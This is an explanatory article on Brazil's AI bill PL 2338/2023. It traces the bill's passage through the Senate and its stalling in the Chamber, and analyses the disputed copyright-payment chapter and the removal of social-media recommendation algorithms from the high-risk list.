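# The disputed clauses of Brazil's AI bill: copyright payment, social-media algorithms and worker protection

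## What is Brazil's AI bill, and where does it stand?

PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It would ban some uses of AI, attach extra duties to uses that lawmakers consider dangerous, and give people rights when an AI system affects them. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and it went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, where it was still pending in November 2026.

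Three parts of the bill were the most disputed. One would require AI developers to pay copyright holders for works used in training. Another would have classified the software that selects and ranks social-media posts as high-risk, but the Senate dropped it shortly before its vote. The third concerns how far the law should protect workers from decisions made by algorithms and from losing their jobs.

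### From a commission of jurists to the Senate

The bill began outside the ordinary committees, in a commission of jurists that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed on 17 February 2022 to prepare a text on AI. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the lawyer Laura Schertel helped write its report. The commission adopted the report after about a year, and in May 2023 Pacheco introduced PL 2338 under his own name. Patrícia Blanco, who chairs Congress's advisory council on media, recounted this history at a hearing in August 2026, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026).

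The Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, on 15 August 2023, again at Pacheco's request, according to a Senado Federal committee report. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, and Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report and the revised text on which a committee votes. Besides Pacheco's bill, the committee considered seven other AI bills, the oldest from 2019, and Gomes's text eventually replaced them all.

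The bill moved slowly in 2024. Gomes presented a first report on 18 June and a supplement on 4 July. On 9 July Marcos Rogério, a senator from Gomes's own party, the right-wing PL, asked the committee to postpone both the discussion and the vote, and it agreed. The committee held a hearing on self-regulation in September, but little more happened until 28 November, when Gomes read out a new version. The Senate's procedural record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), lists these steps.

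Pacheco proposed the bill. Gomes wrote the revised text and decided which amendments to recommend. Viana chaired the meetings, scheduled the votes and negotiated with senators individually, but he had no special control over the wording. On 2 December 2024 he filed an amendment for free-trade zones housing AI data centres, and Gomes rejected it, arguing that duty-free imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

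### What high-risk status means

The Senate text places stricter obligations on more dangerous uses of AI. Article 13 bans a short list of systems outright, including those meant to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material. Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a place at a school or university, and controlling safety in water and electricity networks. Other systems are subject only to the bill's general rules.

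Article 6 would give people affected by a high-risk system the right to have its decision explained, to contest it, and to have a human review it. The main obligation for the companies and public bodies behind the system would be an algorithmic impact assessment (Article 25), a documented study of what the system could do to people's rights and how its operator will limit the harm. The bill also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, which sector regulators would help build. Separate obligations around Article 30 cover general-purpose and generative models, the kind behind chatbots, and are aimed at those that pose a systemic risk.

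Gomes loosened this scheme before the vote. An earlier version would have required operators to carry out a preliminary assessment of every system to determine its tier, but the final version treats that step only as good practice. He presented the change as a concession to economic freedom in a speech transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The concession is bigger than it looks, because the heavier duties depend on a finding that a product falls under Article 14, and a company that skips the assessment may never make that finding.

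Some senators wanted to narrow the high-risk list, but Gomes refused to close it, so that regulators could add uses by applying the criteria in Article 15. He argued that a fixed list would become outdated and give an unfair advantage to any industry left off it. To limit the regulators' discretion, he required them in Article 16 to give reasons for each addition. The SIA, a system coordinating Brazil's existing regulators, would make the additions.

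The Article 15 criteria matter because the list in Article 14 is open, so a use missing from it can still be classified as high-risk later. That is why negotiators in December 2024 bargained over the criteria as well as the list.

### The postponed vote and the deal

Viana's committee was due to vote on Tuesday 3 December 2024. The bill still had powerful opponents, which the news site Brasil de Fato named as Google, Meta and the national industry confederation, CNI. Senators filed 47 amendments on the day before the scheduled vote alone. The committee did not meet on Tuesday, and the vote moved to Thursday 5 December. The procedural record has no explanation for the delay, but Senator Rodrigo Cunha said on Thursday that the extra days had been needed to reach the best possible text.

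The bill probably changed little in those two days. Gomes filed a revised version on the Tuesday, and the Senado Federal published the numbers of the amendments he had accepted. These already included the ones that took internet applications, and with them social-media recommendation systems, off the high-risk list. By Thursday he had accepted only one more, Amendment 157 by Marcos Rogério. It became Article 77, which is meant to prevent anyone from reading the law as a licence to restrict free expression. Gomes had therefore made most of his concessions to the opposition before the postponement.

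Brasil de Fato reported that an agreement between the government and the opposition made the Thursday vote possible. The agreement allowed a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares a text approved without recording individual votes. The opposition got Article 77 and the deletion from the high-risk list. It also got two cuts to provisions on what senators called "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people read. Gomes removed risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, and deleted an article, then numbered 31, that tied generative AI to the same values.

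The government side kept the copyright chapter. Marcos Rogério thought copyright rules belonged in the copyright statute, not in an AI law, but he did not press the point in committee. Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, wanted a stronger right for workers to have a human review an algorithm's decisions. He did not get it but supported the report anyway.

Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, announced that he wanted to reopen Amendments 153 and 157, the opposition's main gains from the deal, on the Senate floor. Marcos Rogério said he expected this. The committee approved the report and asked for urgent treatment in the full Senate.

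Senators filed another 45 amendments, and the Workers' Party, the PL and the Progressistas asked for separate votes on some of them. The parties had withdrawn every request by the end of the session on 10 December, so the expected fight on the floor did not take place. Gomes recommended rejecting all the remaining amendments, and the Senate adopted the committee's text with one drafting change, in Article 44. This vote was also taken without a roll call, but four senators had their opposition noted: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Chamber therefore received the compromise of 5 December almost word for word.

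### What Viana said

Opening the 5 December meeting, Viana said the report might not be everyone's ideal but was the one they had been able to agree on. He also said that it answered very old demands from artists, copyright holders and journalists, and that creative companies needed freedom and legal certainty. He said he had talked to the senators "one by one". Marcos Rogério, who had spent months trying to slow the bill down, thanked him for being firm about putting the bill on the agenda and flexible about the senators' objections.

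Just before the vote, he made a second statement on behalf of all the senators on the committee. "Only those who manipulate fake news fail to defend the integrity of information," he said. He added that with this bill, Brazilian society would stop the irresponsible use of information online and defend the rights of people who turn life's hardships into art.

Viana's remark about artists fits the text. His remark about information integrity is hard to reconcile with it, because both the criterion and the article on that subject had just been removed from the version he was putting to the vote. He also did not speak for the whole committee. Minutes earlier, Marcos Rogério had described the same passages as an opening for a "ministry of truth", a state body with the power to decide what counts as reliable, and had counted their removal as a success. Viana's words are better evidence of his own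 sympathies than of what the senators had agreed. He did not mention recommendation systems by name in either statement, and he said nothing about workers.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. On 29 April the Chamber referred it to a special committee, a temporary body set up for this one bill. Luísa Canziani became its chair. Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, picked the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Ribeiro had already handled the country's tax reform. Congresso em Foco noted that such a committee usually has a term of 40 plenary sessions, which the Chamber can extend.

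The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025) scheduled public hearings from June to September 2025, followed by Ribeiro's report, then debate and a vote. The committee planned to seat speakers with differing views on the same panels, and to begin with how to define AI and which model of regulation to follow. It held 12 hearings in 2025. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025) summarised the 16 September hearing for the committee's members.

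The bill stalled at the second stage. In June 2026 Motta said that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talking to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Senate's agreement matters because any changes by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate, which could restore its own wording. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 3 August Blanco told her council that Ribeiro's report was still pending.

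Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur on 25 August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still placed it there a month later, after the election.

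In early December 2026 the deputies passed a different technology bill, on competition in digital markets. Motta stressed that its text forbids any interference with content moderation or free expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Arguments about free expression had also reshaped the AI bill in the Senate two years earlier.

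Little time remains in the current legislature, which ends on 31 January 2027, with a recess from late December. The Chamber's standing rules shelve many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but they exempt bills that came from the Senate, so PL 2338 should survive. Temporary committees, including the bill's special committee, expire with the legislature. If Ribeiro's report has not gone to a vote by then, the new Chamber will have to set up another committee or find a different route to the floor.

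Two senators who led the bill through the Senate will no longer be there if it comes back after that. Viana lost his seat in October and Pacheco is also leaving, according to Chiodi's *Minas terá Senado renovado em 2027 após derrota de Viana* (2026). Their state, Minas Gerais, elected Domingos Sávio of the PL and Marília Campos of the Workers' Party, according to Senado Notícias' *Minas Gerais elege Domingos Sávio e Marília Campos para o Senado* (2026).

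## What would AI developers have to pay for, and could the duty work?

The copyright chapter kept in the December 2024 deal covers Articles 62 to 66. It would make AI developers disclose the protected works they use, let rights holders forbid the use, and require payment for most uses they don't forbid. A rights holder is whoever owns the economic rights in a work, often a publisher or record label rather than the author. The articles also cover related rights, which belong to performers, record producers and broadcasters.

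Brazil's existing copyright law, as written, is stricter. Article 29 of Law 9.610/1998 requires the author's prior and express permission for any use of a work, including kinds of use not yet invented. The law's list of exceptions does not include AI training. Even Sérgio Branco, a co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro and a critic of the payment duty, said so at the August 2026 hearing, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

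The government says the bill would let a developer use a work unless its owner had forbidden it, and would require the developer to pay for the use. Marina Pita, of the Presidency's communications office, told the hearing that everyone would be included by default and the market would adjust to pay. The bill's wording is less definite. Only Article 63 declares a use lawful, and none of the other articles suspends the rule requiring the owner's consent. A publisher might still sue a developer that trained on a book without asking and then offered to pay.

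### What the articles require

*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the bill's copyright section in full. Under Article 62, a developer would have to publish a summary of the protected content it used on an easily accessible website, subject to trade secrets and later regulation. The chapter defines development to include mining, training, testing, validation and a system's "application". The last term could extend the duties to a chatbot that retrieves and condenses a news story when a user asks about it. *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* (Souza, 2026), by the Culture Ministry's secretary for copyright, Marcos Alves de Souza, lists payment for such output among the matters on which the bill is not explicit enough.

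How detailed the summary must be is also undecided. Branco thinks it is impossible to list individual works, since many photographs have no title, and would have developers name their datasets instead. Luca Schirru, a copyright researcher, asks for much more, including the sources, the collection period and whether the material was behind a paywall. He makes the case in *Contribuições da EGEDA Brasil para o PL 2338/2023*, a submission he wrote for a society that collects royalties for owners of audiovisual works. Schirru's position is stronger if the payment duty stays, because a little-known author cannot claim money for a use she cannot discover.

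Article 63 makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of content, which scientists use to find patterns and developers use as a step in training AI. Research bodies, schools and universities, museums, public archives and libraries could mine protected works without infringing copyright if they had lawful access and no commercial purpose. They could use only as much as the project needed, and could not harm the owners' economic interests or compete with normal sales. They would have to store copies securely, keep them no longer than necessary, and never display or circulate them. The exception would not cover institutions linked to, affiliated with or controlled by a for-profit supplier of AI systems. Separately, any public or private body could mine data to fight copyright infringement.

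Under Article 64, the opt-out clause, an owner may forbid the use of a work in any case that Article 63 does not cover. The article sets no procedure for objecting and does not require developers to check for objections. If the owner objects after training, the developer remains liable for damages under existing law, but the article does not require it to retrain the model. Souza told the hearing that publishers in Europe who opted out had sometimes lost their place in search results. The government has therefore asked the deputies to require technical means of opting out and to ban that kind of retaliation.

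Article 65 would require any AI operator (the bill's *agente de IA*, whoever develops, distributes or uses a system) to pay for protected content it uses in mining, training or development. Rights holders could negotiate through collecting societies under Law 9.610 or directly with the operator, and they could license their content for free. The payment would have to be reasonable and proportionate, and take into account the operator's size and how the system's output competes with the originals. The article sets no payment rates and no procedure for when negotiations fail.

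The article would let owners charge only if they live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. It is hard to tell from the wording whether a Brazilian novelist living in Lisbon counts as a national or as a foreign resident. Neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable duty to pay for training, so their publishers could probably collect nothing. They could still forbid the use, because Article 64 has no such limit.

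Article 66 adds little to existing law, since it would require AI systems that use a person's image or voice to respect the personality rights already in the Civil Code. The Culture Ministry wants stronger protection, according to the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais' *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025). Its proposal would stop performers from signing away their voice and image, cap the length of licences, and require a new payment when someone uses a digital replica.

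### One novel, three developers

Suppose a novelist in Recife has sold the economic rights in her book to a publisher in São Paulo, and three developers train models on it.

If a federal university buys the e-book and trains a language model on it for research, Article 63 covers the project as long as it stays non-commercial, and the university should owe nothing. But Article 65, unlike Article 64, has no exemption for uses under Article 63, so read literally, the bill would require the university to pay. Schirru proposes adding a line that exempts such uses from the rest of the section. It is also unclear whether the university would qualify if a software company funds the laboratory, because the bill does not define a "linked" institution. Brazil's innovation law encourages such partnerships, and Schirru would exclude only institutions in which a commercial AI supplier has a majority stake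 or decision-making power.

A start-up in Florianópolis uses the same book to train a writing assistant and sells subscriptions. It must cover the book in its published summary, respect any objection from the publisher, and pay the publisher, though its small size should lower the price. The novelist gets whatever share her contract gives her, which may be nothing. If the two companies cannot agree on a price, the article does not settle whether the start-up may keep using the book in the meantime.

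An American company that trains its chatbot in Virginia and sells it to Brazilians probably owes nothing under the bill for the copies it made in Virginia. Article 65 has no rule on where training takes place, and copyright normally applies country by country. The small domestic firm is the only one of the three that clearly has to pay.

### Would training move abroad?

Branco's main objection follows from that last case. He told the August hearing that if training costs money in Brazil and is free elsewhere, developers will train elsewhere, and Brazil will import the finished models without collecting anything for its authors. He also doubts that Brazil can extend its law to training done abroad. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, the extent of protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. He reads this to mean that a Brazilian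 whose work a company copied in Virginia has to bring a claim in the United States, under American law.

She may well get nothing under American law. The United States has no statute on AI training, and its courts apply fair use, a flexible defence for uses that transform a work. Maranhão's *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* summarises two rulings from 2025. One judge held that Anthropic's training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that its storage of pirated copies was not. Another found for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence of harm, but accepted that competition from AI output could defeat the defence in a different case. In August 2026, Souza was still waiting for a decision in *The New York Times*' suit against OpenAI, which he expected to guide other courts.

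A 2019 EU directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has expressly reserved the rights. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. The Brazilian bill also lets owners opt out, but if an owner does not, a developer can use the work for free in the EU and would have to pay in Brazil. European law is not settled either. In late July 2026, a Munich court ruled against Suno, a music generator, in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA.

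The Culture Ministry's reply to Branco is that a foreign company must obey Brazilian law if it wants to sell in Brazil, wherever it trained its model. This is weak as a description of the Senate text, because the ministry can't point to an article that applies the payment duty to foreign training, but it is stronger as a proposal. The government has asked Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, to require payment whenever a system is on the Brazilian market, even if all the data mining and training happened abroad. Souza compared this to data-protection laws that already apply to foreign companies.

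That amendment would remove most of the incentive to leave, because a developer selling in Brazil would owe the same wherever it trained. Branco warned that the amendment could cause trouble under international law. The risk looks smaller if the sale in Brazil triggers the payment and Brazil does not rule on copying done in Virginia. But a charge on sales would not be an ordinary copyright royalty, and the government would still need to find out what a foreign company had used.

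### Start-ups, owners and authors

Branco argues that large companies can afford to license big catalogues but start-ups and non-profits may not be able to, so licensing costs would protect the incumbents. Schirru added at the same hearing that the bill gives small firms and open models lighter treatment elsewhere but not in the copyright section. This is slightly unfair, because the text makes the operator's size a factor in the price. Still, a lower price does not spare a start-up the work of finding owners and negotiating with them. Pita proposes collective management, which would let a company pay what it owes in one place. She noted that streaming services already distribute royalties through complex systems. Her plan would help only if enough owners joined, and the Senate text does not oblige them to.

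Branco also objects to who would receive the money. Article 65 provides for payment to rights holders, but many authors have sold their rights. A publisher could license an illustrator's drawings, and she could then lose commissions to the system trained on them. Pita replied that if publishers and labels prosper, the work they buy becomes more valuable and artists will earn more too. That may happen, but Article 65 doesn't require it, and the government evidently did not want to rely on it. It has proposed giving individual creators a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer, with compulsory collective management for individuals and very small companies.

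Branco accepted that this would help with existing works but said it would do nothing about commissions that creators never receive. Souza answered that creators would at least have been paid for their past work. Caio Loures, a member of the council holding the hearing, said film and television contracts are based on a presumption that contributors assign their rights to the producer, so the new right might require changes to Law 9.610.

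Schirru warns that a single author could receive next to nothing if payment is proportional to each work's share of a training set.

### What the industries asked for

Artists campaigned for the bill's copyright section before it took its present form. In a joint letter, *CARTA IA SENADORES 2024* (2024), lawyers' organisations and bodies from the audiovisual, publishing, drama and news industries asked senators to write creators' rights into the bill. On the day of the Senate vote, the singers Paula Lima, Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena, the actor Paulo Betti and the producer Paula Lavigne were among a group that met Rodrigo Pacheco, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. By September 2025 three coalitions were lobbying for the section, including one from the Latin American music industry.

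They agree on keeping the payment duty but disagree on much else. The record industry wants to drop the reciprocity rule, according to Pró-Música Brasil's *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* (2025). It prefers the Berne principle of national treatment, under which a country protects foreign authors as it protects its own. That would end the discount on foreign works but would also send more of the money abroad.

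Publishers object to the research exception in Article 63. Morato (2025), in *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023*, speaking for the reprographic rights association ABDR, asks the deputies to keep every article except that one. He argues that it fails the treaties' three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner. He overstates his case, because Article 63 forbids institutions from distributing works, though he says it would let them, and its conditions already exclude uses that compete with normal sales or harm the owners' interests. His objection that the list of institutions is broad is stronger.

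In their submission, the audiovisual producers defend the exception and would limit the payment duty to generative AI, arguing that other systems do not produce substitutes for the works they analyse. Schirru, in *Direitos Autorais e o PL 2338/23*, cites research by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé which found that countries requiring owners' consent produce a smaller share of data-mining research. The finding is a correlation, but it is in the expected direction.

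Journalists want both payment and an exception. Their federation, Fenaj, asked for compulsory payment at a hearing on 10 September 2025, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript. Carla Egydio, who represents journalism organisations on the council that held the 2026 hearing, wants the exception in Article 63 to cover newsrooms again, as it did in earlier drafts, so that fact-checkers can mine social media and public sources. The two demands are compatible, since checking facts does not produce a rival newspaper. Even if developers paid for training, a chatbot could still pass on the substance of an investigation without copying its wording because, as Branco pointed out, copyright does not protect facts.

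Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, made the case for developers. Its *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* (2025) treats data mining as learning, not copying, and would regulate a system's output instead of its input. It proposes a summary that names only the databases, a mining exception open to companies, and an opt-out by machine-readable notice. Voluntary deals would replace the duty to pay. The proposal is close to the European rule and would suit start-ups, but creators who never post the right notice would get nothing. According to Pita, AI companies themselves have shown interest in a levy collected by the state, largely because it would be simple to pay.

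### Charging for the product instead of the training

Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, proposes letting developers train on any literary or artistic work without permission. In return, those selling systems that can replace human work would pay a share of their revenue to collective cultural organisations. He drafted two articles to this effect, which also preserve claims over infringing output and require developers to disclose where their data came from. He argues that a model extracts patterns from millions of works together, so it makes little sense to price each one separately. The plan avoids most of the bargaining and works equally well for models trained abroad. But it takes away authors' power to refuse, and the Constitution gives them an exclusive right over the use of their works.

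Schirru's levy would leave copyright law unchanged. Large companies would pay a CIDE, a federal contribution earmarked for a particular purpose, when they sell generative systems likely to displace human creators. Schirru suggests a progressive rate on subscriptions or gross revenue but does not set one. The proceeds would fund public AI research, cultural projects and a basic income for creative workers, including those not covered by any licence. The levy would also apply to models trained by distillation, meaning on another model's output, which makes the original books hard to trace.

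The weaknesses of Schirru's levy are mostly political. It needs a separate law, as Schirru accepts. Pita objected that a public levy cannot extinguish a private right, so authors could still sue. Souza feared that companies would complain of paying twice, and that Congress would then keep a low levy and drop the copyright payment. His fear is plausible because the companies find the levy attractive. But the government has moved towards Schirru's idea with its own amendment, which requires payment for any system sold in Brazil. Both proposals would charge for access to the Brazilian market, and they differ mainly in whether the money goes to the owners of particular works or to a public fund.

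### Could the deputies delete the section?

On 8 July 2026 Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB), a lawyers' association, warned in a motion that deputies were discussing removing all or part of the section. She asked the institute to take up the matter. She named no deputy and cited no draft, so the motion is evidence of discussions but not of a decision. According to Caldero, the payment duty was still in the bill in early November, but the Senate text stands in any case until the Chamber votes on another one.

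The Culture Ministry argues that deleting the copyright clauses would not make training free, because companies would fall back under the consent rule. It counted at least six breaches of Law 9.610 for every work used without permission, a figure that Souza later raised to seven. Maranhão doubts that training infringes copyright at all and would leave the question to judges, and Egydio noted that Brazilian courts have decided too few cases to settle it. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI, but the two sides settled. Souza called the settlement close to a confession, though companies also settle to avoid cost and risk.

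Without the copyright section, owners would lose the published summary and the new right to payment, but developers would still have no clear permission to copy works for training. This would be less of a problem for companies that train abroad than for the Brazilian start-ups whose costs the critics cite, because the start-ups copy works in Brazil, where Law 9.610 applies.

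## Why were social-media algorithms taken off the high-risk list?

Three senators asked to remove social-media algorithms from the list, and Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, agreed. He said the item was too vague and could harm free expression. He rejected amendments that would have kept or reworded it, and then accepted an article that leaves the subject to a separate law.

### The item and its removal

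In June 2024, social-media algorithms were the last item on the high-risk list, as Article 14, XIII. The item covered internet services that curate, recommend or distribute content on a large scale and mostly automatically, "with the aim of maximising time of use and engagement", according to *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Gomes, 2024).

The item on social-media algorithms last appears in the 28 November 2024 version, as Article 14, VIII. In *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil backed that version but warned that industry was pushing to delete the item. The wording had probably narrowed by then. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Classificação de Riscos* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 50 civil-society organisations, asked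 the deputies to restore a version limited to systems that could pose "relevant risks" to free expression, access to information and other fundamental rights.

Marcos Rogério (amendment 153), Mecias de Jesus (165) and Izalci Lucas (183) submitted the three amendments on 2 December. Gomes dropped the item from his report the next day. According to the Senado Federal minutes, he told the committee that the item was "excessively generic" and that its imprecision could have undesirable effects on important sectors and on free expression. He did not name the sectors or give an example.

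Gomes had a point about vagueness, since "relevant risks" to fundamental rights could describe almost any large website, but that was a reason to rewrite the item rather than remove it. He rejected two amendments, 177 and 179, that would have kept or changed it. He also rejected Amendment 189, from Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party, which would have treated large-scale distribution of content as high-risk on services that minors use or that affect their rights. Gomes argued that Article 13 already protected children by banning AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, but that ban doesn't cover a feed that leads a teenager from dieting videos to extreme fasting.

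### What went with it

Regulators might still have added recommendation systems later, because the high-risk list is open, but two changes to the criteria in Article 15 made this harder. In November Gomes removed large-scale use as a criterion, arguing that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, according to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). This was a poor reason, because the June criterion measured how many people a system affected, over what area and how often, and did not mention training data. In December he removed the criteria on risks to information integrity and the democratic process, which were probably the two that fitted social media best. He did not list the June draft's criteria on health and children's development among his December cuts.

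The deleted Article 31, as quoted by Brasil de Fato, would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity before selling a system. Gomes justified the deletion by the need to protect free expression, which does not explain why the environmental duty was also removed.

Information integrity remains one of the bill's stated foundations. Randolfe Rodrigues said the principle had survived, and André Fernandes, who directs a technology-law institute in Recife and belongs to the Coalizão, thought the cuts might therefore make little difference. That seems optimistic, because a foundation can help a judge interpret the law but does not require companies to do anything specific.

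### A separate law

Article 77 goes further than removing these algorithms from the high-risk list. It comes from Amendment 157, which allows only specific legislation to regulate the online circulation of content where this could affect free expression, "including the use of AI for content moderation and recommendation".

*Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (Rogério, 2024) bases the proposal on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if they have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. Rogério wanted to stop regulators from imposing such restrictions through their own rules. He assumes that a duty to assess a recommendation system restricts speech, which his opponents dispute.

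The wording of the change is a little narrower than Reporters Without Borders' reading, which was that it left moderation and recommendation systems outside the law altogether. A duty to tell users that software chose their videos should survive, because it hardly affects free expression. But a platform could cite Article 77 to oppose any attempt by the SIA, the bill's system of regulators, to classify feeds as high-risk.

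The most obvious candidate for a separate law was PL 2630/2020, the "Fake News bill", which would have regulated platforms more broadly, but Congress had already shelved it in 2024. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil’s “Fake News Bill”* (2025) attributes its defeat to lobbying by technology companies and their growing ties with the far right. Leaving recommendation systems to specific legislation therefore meant that, at least for the time being, no such law would cover them.

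### One video feed under both texts

Suppose a video platform's software notices that a 15-year-old watches dieting videos to the end, and recommends more extreme ones.

Under the June 2024 draft, the feed would be high-risk. The platform would have to document how the system works, log its operation, and test it for reliability and discriminatory results. It would also have to carry out an impact assessment, estimating how many people the feed could harm and how seriously, and planning how to reduce the harm. It would share the assessment with the authority and tell the public about the remaining risks. The draft also required the platform to name a governance officer, a requirement Gomes dropped in November. If the Senate had kept the item, the girl would also have had the Article 6 rights over the feed's decisions, though it is hard to say what counts as a "decision" in a stream of recommendations.

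Under the Senate text, the platform has none of these duties unless a regulator adds feeds to the high-risk list. Article 5 still applies, because it covers systems at every level of risk. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) reproduces the article. The platform must tell the girl, in a form she can easily understand, that she is dealing with an automated system. It must also obey data-protection law and not discriminate unlawfully. Systems intended for vulnerable groups must consider those groups' best interests, but a platform could argue that a feed for the general public is not intended for children.

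Article 13 also bans AI designed to induce behaviour that damages people's health. The ban depends on the system's purpose, which the Coalizão calls hard to prove. It would probably not cover this feed, because its purpose is to keep the girl watching and the harm is a side effect.

### Would the item have regulated speech?

Marcos Rogério's warning about a "ministry of truth" is a good objection to the criterion on information integrity, because a regulator applying it would need some view of what is true. Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024) reports that Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, admitted that the concept was new and that specialists did not agree on its meaning. The objection is weaker against the item on recommendation systems, because the June version only required a regulator to establish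 that a large automated system was meant to keep people watching, without judging any of the videos.

Martins (2025), in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, reports that the platforms' arguments came mostly from sympathetic senators and from experts connected to organisations the platforms funded. In March 2024 a Brazilian delegation met executives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington. Two senators from the trip later filed dozens of amendments, some of them identically worded. Anonymous sources told Nucleo (*In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material*, 2024) that technology companies and their allies had warned of damage to recommendation algorithms and to free expression. These reports are good evidence of lobbying, but they do not show who wrote the three amendments. The Senate refused to give reporters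 its visitor lists for 3 to 5 December.

The companies had opposed the Fake News bill much more loudly. Google put a message on its Brazilian home page saying that the bill would confuse people about what was true. An anonymous document that circulated among Evangelical members of Congress claimed the bill could lead to bans on parts of the Bible. According to press reports cited in SOMO's *Brazil*, Câmara-e.net, a trade association representing Meta and other firms, said it had written the document. That history helps explain why senators were quick to see censorship in an AI bill that did not require anyone to remove posts.

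The Coalizão replied that putting recommendation systems on the list was not the same as regulating platforms. It pointed to research on discrimination by these systems, their poor performance in some languages and their influence on behaviour, and said children and older people needed particular protection. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders made a similar argument about information integrity, saying it meant making systems more reliable and would not force platforms to moderate individual posts.

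They are right that none of the duties in the June draft concerns an individual post, but the duties could still affect lawful speech. If a platform's assessment finds that its feed harms teenagers by promoting extreme dieting videos, the natural remedy is to recommend fewer of them, even though many are legal. A regulator reviewing the platform's plan would then have some influence over how many people see those videos. The Coalizão also made its case harder to argue by defending the item as a way to regulate automated content moderation, which is closer to what the opposition feared than the item's wording.

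A narrower item could have met much of the objection. It might have covered autoplay, endless scrolling and a way to turn off personalised recommendations, while forbidding regulators to favour or suppress viewpoints. Gomes deleted the whole item, including the parts that had little to do with speech.

### What digital-rights groups made of the result

The groups disliked the deletion but still supported the bill. Martins reports that after the vote, Data Privacy Brasil said the bill "remains protective of fundamental rights". Paula Guedes of the Coalizão told Brasil de Fato that the text secured the minimum and that the Chamber should deal with further issues. Fernandes said the cuts on information integrity further watered down the text. Reporters Without Borders was more critical and called the technology companies' interference "concerning".

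Their support makes sense if the alternative was no law, because the bill still regulates AI in hiring, education and public services. It also let the senators remove the item without losing the bill's main civil-society supporters.

### What other rules now cover

On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court changed the rules on platforms' liability for what users post. Until then, a platform was generally liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove a post. It can now be liable after a private notice in many cases, although defamation claims still need a court order. The court presumes liability for illegal content in advertisements and paid promotion, and for content spread by networks of bots. Platforms must also act against the mass circulation of certain serious crimes, such as terrorism and sexual offences against children, and are liable for systemic failures to do so.

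The ruling therefore affects recommendation systems when they spread illegal material, but it does not require impact assessments or address legal but compulsive feeds. The court's rules apply until Congress passes new ones, which American pressure has made politically harder. After Donald Trump threatened tariffs of up to 50% in July 2025, Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin met Meta, Google and other companies and said Brazil "should not rush" to regulate Big Tech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech's Proxy War Against Brazil's New Platform Accountability Rules*.

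ECA Digital (Law 15.211/2025), the law protecting children online, comes much closer to the deleted item. In force since March 2026, it requires services to take reasonable steps, from the design stage onwards, to reduce the risk of exposing minors to certain harmful content or recommending it to them, including content that encourages self-harm. It also requires default settings that limit features such as autoplay, and control over personalised recommendations, with an option to switch them off. This law would protect the 15-year-old in the example better than the Senate's AI bill would.

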